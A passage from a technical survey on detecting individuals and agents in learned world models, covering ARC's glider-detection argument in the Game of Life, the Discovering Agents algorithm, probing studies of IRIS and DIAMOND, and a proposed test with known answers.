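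The argument then serves as a detector. To decide whether a glider caused a particular coincidence between the sensors, the scientists check whether the first two events occurred in the model on that occasion. They can do this without understanding the argument or defining a glider.

One difficulty is that a fuller argument will include other ways to produce the same readings, such as an acorn, a seven-cell pattern that grows for thousands of ticks. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation and acorns explain the rest. ARC would set a threshold, say 99.9%, and flag a new case if any argument that explains at least that much fails to cover it. An argument that leaves out acorns still explains 99.99%, so the detector flags every acorn.

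The detector would also flag some real gliders. If a glider gun, a pattern that repeatedly produces gliders, formed in an unusual place, its gliders would not have come from the starting grid, and the argument wouldn't cover them. ARC hopes to solve this by looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, which is the glider passing A rather than whatever made the glider. The detector would also require the argument to explain why each sensor fired on this occasion. ARC was unsure whether this would work, because it's unclear what a correlation means in a single case.

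A third problem could make the detector useless by making every new run look anomalous. Each new run has some property that was rare in training, such as a particular combination of live cells. One could split the argument into "this combination occurs and a glider travels" and "it doesn't occur and a glider travels", and discard the first case. The second case still explains nearly all the training data but not the new run. ARC suggests considering only parts of one argument, which avoids the problem because the combination doesn't appear in that argument.

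The resulting notion of identity is unusual because it depends on an individual's origin. If a glider hits debris and a new glider immediately forms on the same path, ARC expects the detector to reject the new glider, which agrees with Beer's convention. If a glider starts to fall apart and a second piece of debris restores it, whether the detector accepts it depends on how common such repairs were in training. Similarly, an exact atomic copy of a strawberry would not count as a strawberry, because the usual causes of strawberries didn't produce it. By contrast, Cool and colleagues counted a Lenia creature as recovered if it regained its profile.

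The hardest step is also easier in this example because the model contains an explicit grid on which the five cells can appear. ARC doesn't know whether the approach will extend to networks with trillions of parameters.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) looks for adaptation, whereas ARC looks for the cause of a regularity. It defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block water as well as a valve, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

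Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right wins the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left wins it 30% of the time. If an experimenter changes the cheese's probability of being on the right to 0.1, these percentages swap, and a mouse that has had time to notice will start going left.

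The algorithm recovers this from experiments:

1. List the variables: here the choice, the position and whether the mouse gets the cheese. Give each one a second variable, its mechanism, that fixes how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule.
2. For every pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, change one, and draw an arrow if the other responds.
3. Mark an arrow between two mechanisms as terminal if it passes two checks. The arrow must remain when the first variable no longer affects anything further on, and it must vanish when the second variable no longer affects anything.
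4. Call a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a goal if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and goals that these arrows connect belong to one agent.

The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule is terminal, but the arrow from the ice's mechanism is not, because the mouse ignores the ice once its own position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The algorithm therefore identifies the cheese as the mouse's goal and its position as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that the result is correct under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best policy for their goals and respond to every change the experimenter makes.

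This test also handles the corridor example that was a problem for Orseau and colleagues' method, because the experimenter would move the balloon. By the same test, a glider isn't an agent, since no change to what lies ahead of it would make it adopt a new way of responding.

Most trained systems also fail this test. A thermostat would keep operating the same way if its heater began to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with its design process. Similarly, for a policy with frozen weights, they count the training process as the agent. The Lenia creatures that a search selected for surviving obstacles would presumably also count as agents only together with that search.

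For learned world models, the main obstacle is that somebody has to choose the variables. The algorithm finds the arrows between variables, but Kenton and colleagues offer only modelling advice on how to choose them. The choice can change the result. If the list omits a goal, the algorithm labels that goal's causes as goals instead. In one common training set-up, an actor chooses moves and a critic scores them. The algorithm finds two agents with different goals in this system, but with fewer variables it finds only one. It also identifies a human and a robot that share one goal as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error to be fixed.

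The number of experiments also grows quickly. With 20 two-valued variables, the procedure may have to test each of 380 ordered pairs under 262,144 settings of the other variables, or about 100 million combinations. Nobody could run this procedure on the hundreds of raw numbers in a hidden layer, though Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient ones exist.

### Probes and interventions on trained models

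To study what a trained world model represents, researchers usually begin with a probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the network's latent variables. Its score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed IRIS and the diffusion model DIAMOND on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong. The probes were trained to predict the ball's position, the score and the positions of the paddles, including the opponent's in Pong.

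In both models, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position fairly well in Breakout (0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND) and very well in Pong (0.97 and 0.98). They scored above 0.99 for the player's paddle in Breakout, but so did a probe on the raw pixels, so finding the paddle inside the network shows very little. The ball is better evidence, because the raw-pixel probe scored −1.31 for it in Breakout. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) includes a similar condition in its definition of a "world model", requiring that the representation not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

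To check that the network uses these representations, Zhang shifted the hidden state of IRIS along the direction that a probe had found. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and shifts for the paddle had about 16 times the effect of shifts for the ball. But larger shifts in almost any direction could change the predictions more, and Zhang did not measure whether the paddle moved to the intended place. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A single edit must start the intended course of events, which the model then continues by itself, and the outcome must differ from those of no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

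Models with similarly high probe scores can also differ greatly in how useful they are. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four working versions of a model on a pushing task. Their probe scores differed by less than 0.03, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

Interventions on the environment work well when the variables already match the objects. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) trained a latent world model on the effects of actions in a synthetic system of this kind, and the model identified the object an action touched in 99.95% of test cases. Many other studies specify the agents in the model's design. *SWAM* (2026), a world model for multiplayer 3D games, receives one token for each of four players, including any who are off screen, so the number of players is given in advance.

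The experiment closest to finding agents in a learned world model used much simpler agents. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) connected two small random machines with memory so that each one's output was the other's input, and trained a transformer to predict the combined sequence. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each possible memory state of each machine. They found that the transformer stores both sets of probabilities in separate parts of its latent space, and linear probes recovered them with an R² of at least 0.992.

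Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the part of the network's representation for one machine with values from a different sequence. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the one an ideal observer would make after the same change. This is a targeted intervention on the network's representation of one agent, although they couldn't steer every process they tried in this way.

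A network can represent two machines in fewer dimensions by storing them separately. Suppose each machine has three memory states, and one machine sends one of two symbols. Storing every combination takes up to 3 × 3 × 2 − 1 = 17 dimensions, while storing the machines separately takes 3 + (3 × 2) − 2 = 7. Pressure to compress therefore favors keeping agents separate, which is encouraging for attempts to find them.

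A theorem in the same paper weakens that hope. Any joint process can be presented as two machines in feedback, whether or not two machines produced it. A process can therefore always be divided into interacting parts, and the only reason to prefer one division over another is that it saves more dimensions. Grouping the symbols more coarsely can also destroy the separation. Ehrlich and colleagues could locate the two parts only because they had built the machines and knew which probabilities to look for.

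None of these experiments uses a measure of individuality. In each, the researchers chose the paddle, the object or the machine beforehand, just as Beer chose the glider, and then looked for a trace of it.

### An agent in the model and the model as an agent

Ehrlich and colleagues' result supports the claim that a model represents an agent, but not the claims that an agent contains a model or that the model is itself an agent. The probabilities they found are the transformer's estimates of a machine's memory, not the machine's own beliefs, and the machines are outside the network.

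A measure of individuality would detect different things in a world model's units and in the events the model generates. The units that store a glider's position are still there after the glider has broken up, so a high autonomy score for those units would show that the network retains information, not that the glider maintains itself. To test the glider, one would have to run the model forward and apply the measure to the events it generates, much as one applies it to the grid that a Game of Life program produces.

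On the second claim, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a model of the environment can be extracted from the policy of any sufficiently general agent, and that this model must become more accurate as the agent performs better or pursues more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, though the model extracted from a random agent is less accurate. Both proofs start with an agent that has already been identified.

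Kenton and colleagues' definition would exclude a world model with frozen weights that only outputs predictions, because it wouldn't adapt if those predictions began to affect the environment. The training process would adapt, since it adjusts the weights to make the predictions more accurate. A program that plans with the world model could also qualify, if it detects that its actions have new consequences and changes its plans. Any report of an agent in such a system should therefore specify whether the agent is the planner, the training process or a character in the predicted events.

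### A test with known answers

The natural test is to train a model on Game of Life runs, where the individuals are known, and see which methods recover them from the model's latent variables. The parts of this test exist, but the experiments above do not combine them.

The grid has to be larger than Guo and Liu's eight-by-eight grid, where a glider, its ring and the next layer of cells would fill 46 of the 64 cells. LifeGPT and the networks of Ahmed and Davis used 32-by-32 grids. By Beer's formula, a random start on a grid of that size contains at most about 0.12 gliders on average. The training runs would therefore need gliders, blocks and blinkers placed at random, sometimes independently and sometimes in pairs that always appear together.

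The test should use a model that benefits from representing objects. A single glider on a 32-by-32 grid with joined edges can take 16 forms in each of 1,024 positions. Those 16,384 possibilities take 14 bits to describe, compared with 1,024 bits for the whole grid, so a model that must compress the grid through a narrow layer would benefit from storing the glider's position and form. Another option is to give the model only a few sensor readings, as in ARC's example. In either case, the model should first pass Guo and Liu's test of complete runs. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a failure came from the method or the model.

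Each method would then select groups of latent variables without seeing the labels. To score a group, an experimenter could replace its values with those from another run in which the glider is somewhere else, and let the model continue. The group would pass if the predicted glider appears in the new place and travels on normally, while a block elsewhere on the grid stays unchanged. Random groups of the same size and groups selected for the wrong object would serve as controls. A probe trained on shuffled targets, the baseline in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), would show how much a probe can recover by chance.

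The methods would probably run into different problems:

| Method | What it would work on | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Process closure | Which latent variables influence which | Nearly everything influences everything, so the only closed network may be the whole layer |
| Filters based on light cones | Sampled runs of the latent variables | Influence can cross the whole layer in one step, so there are no narrow cones |
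| Measures of integration | Small groups of latent variables | Scores depend on how the network mixes its quantities |
| Autonomy, with states set by hand | Groups filled with values from other runs | Larger groups never score lower |
| Blanket detection | Time series of the latent variables | One variable may belong to two objects |
| *Discovering Agents* | A chosen list of variables | Someone must choose the list, and the right answer for a glider is "no agent" |

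Some questions have no agreed answer even on the true grid, such as whether two blocks with an empty column between them are one object, or which glider survives a collision. These cases should not count towards the score, but they would show which convention each method follows. Testing the methods on two further models, one trained only on blank grids and one trained on the parity rule, would catch false positives.

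A test of agency needs a world other than the Game of Life, where there is no agreement that any small pattern is an agent. Kenton and colleagues' mouse example would work. One model could learn from runs of a mouse that adapts when the ice or the cheese changes, and another from runs of a mouse that always goes right. A useful method should find an agent only in the first model. But the two mice behave identically as long as the cheese stays on the right, so the method can tell the models apart only if someone moves the cheese.
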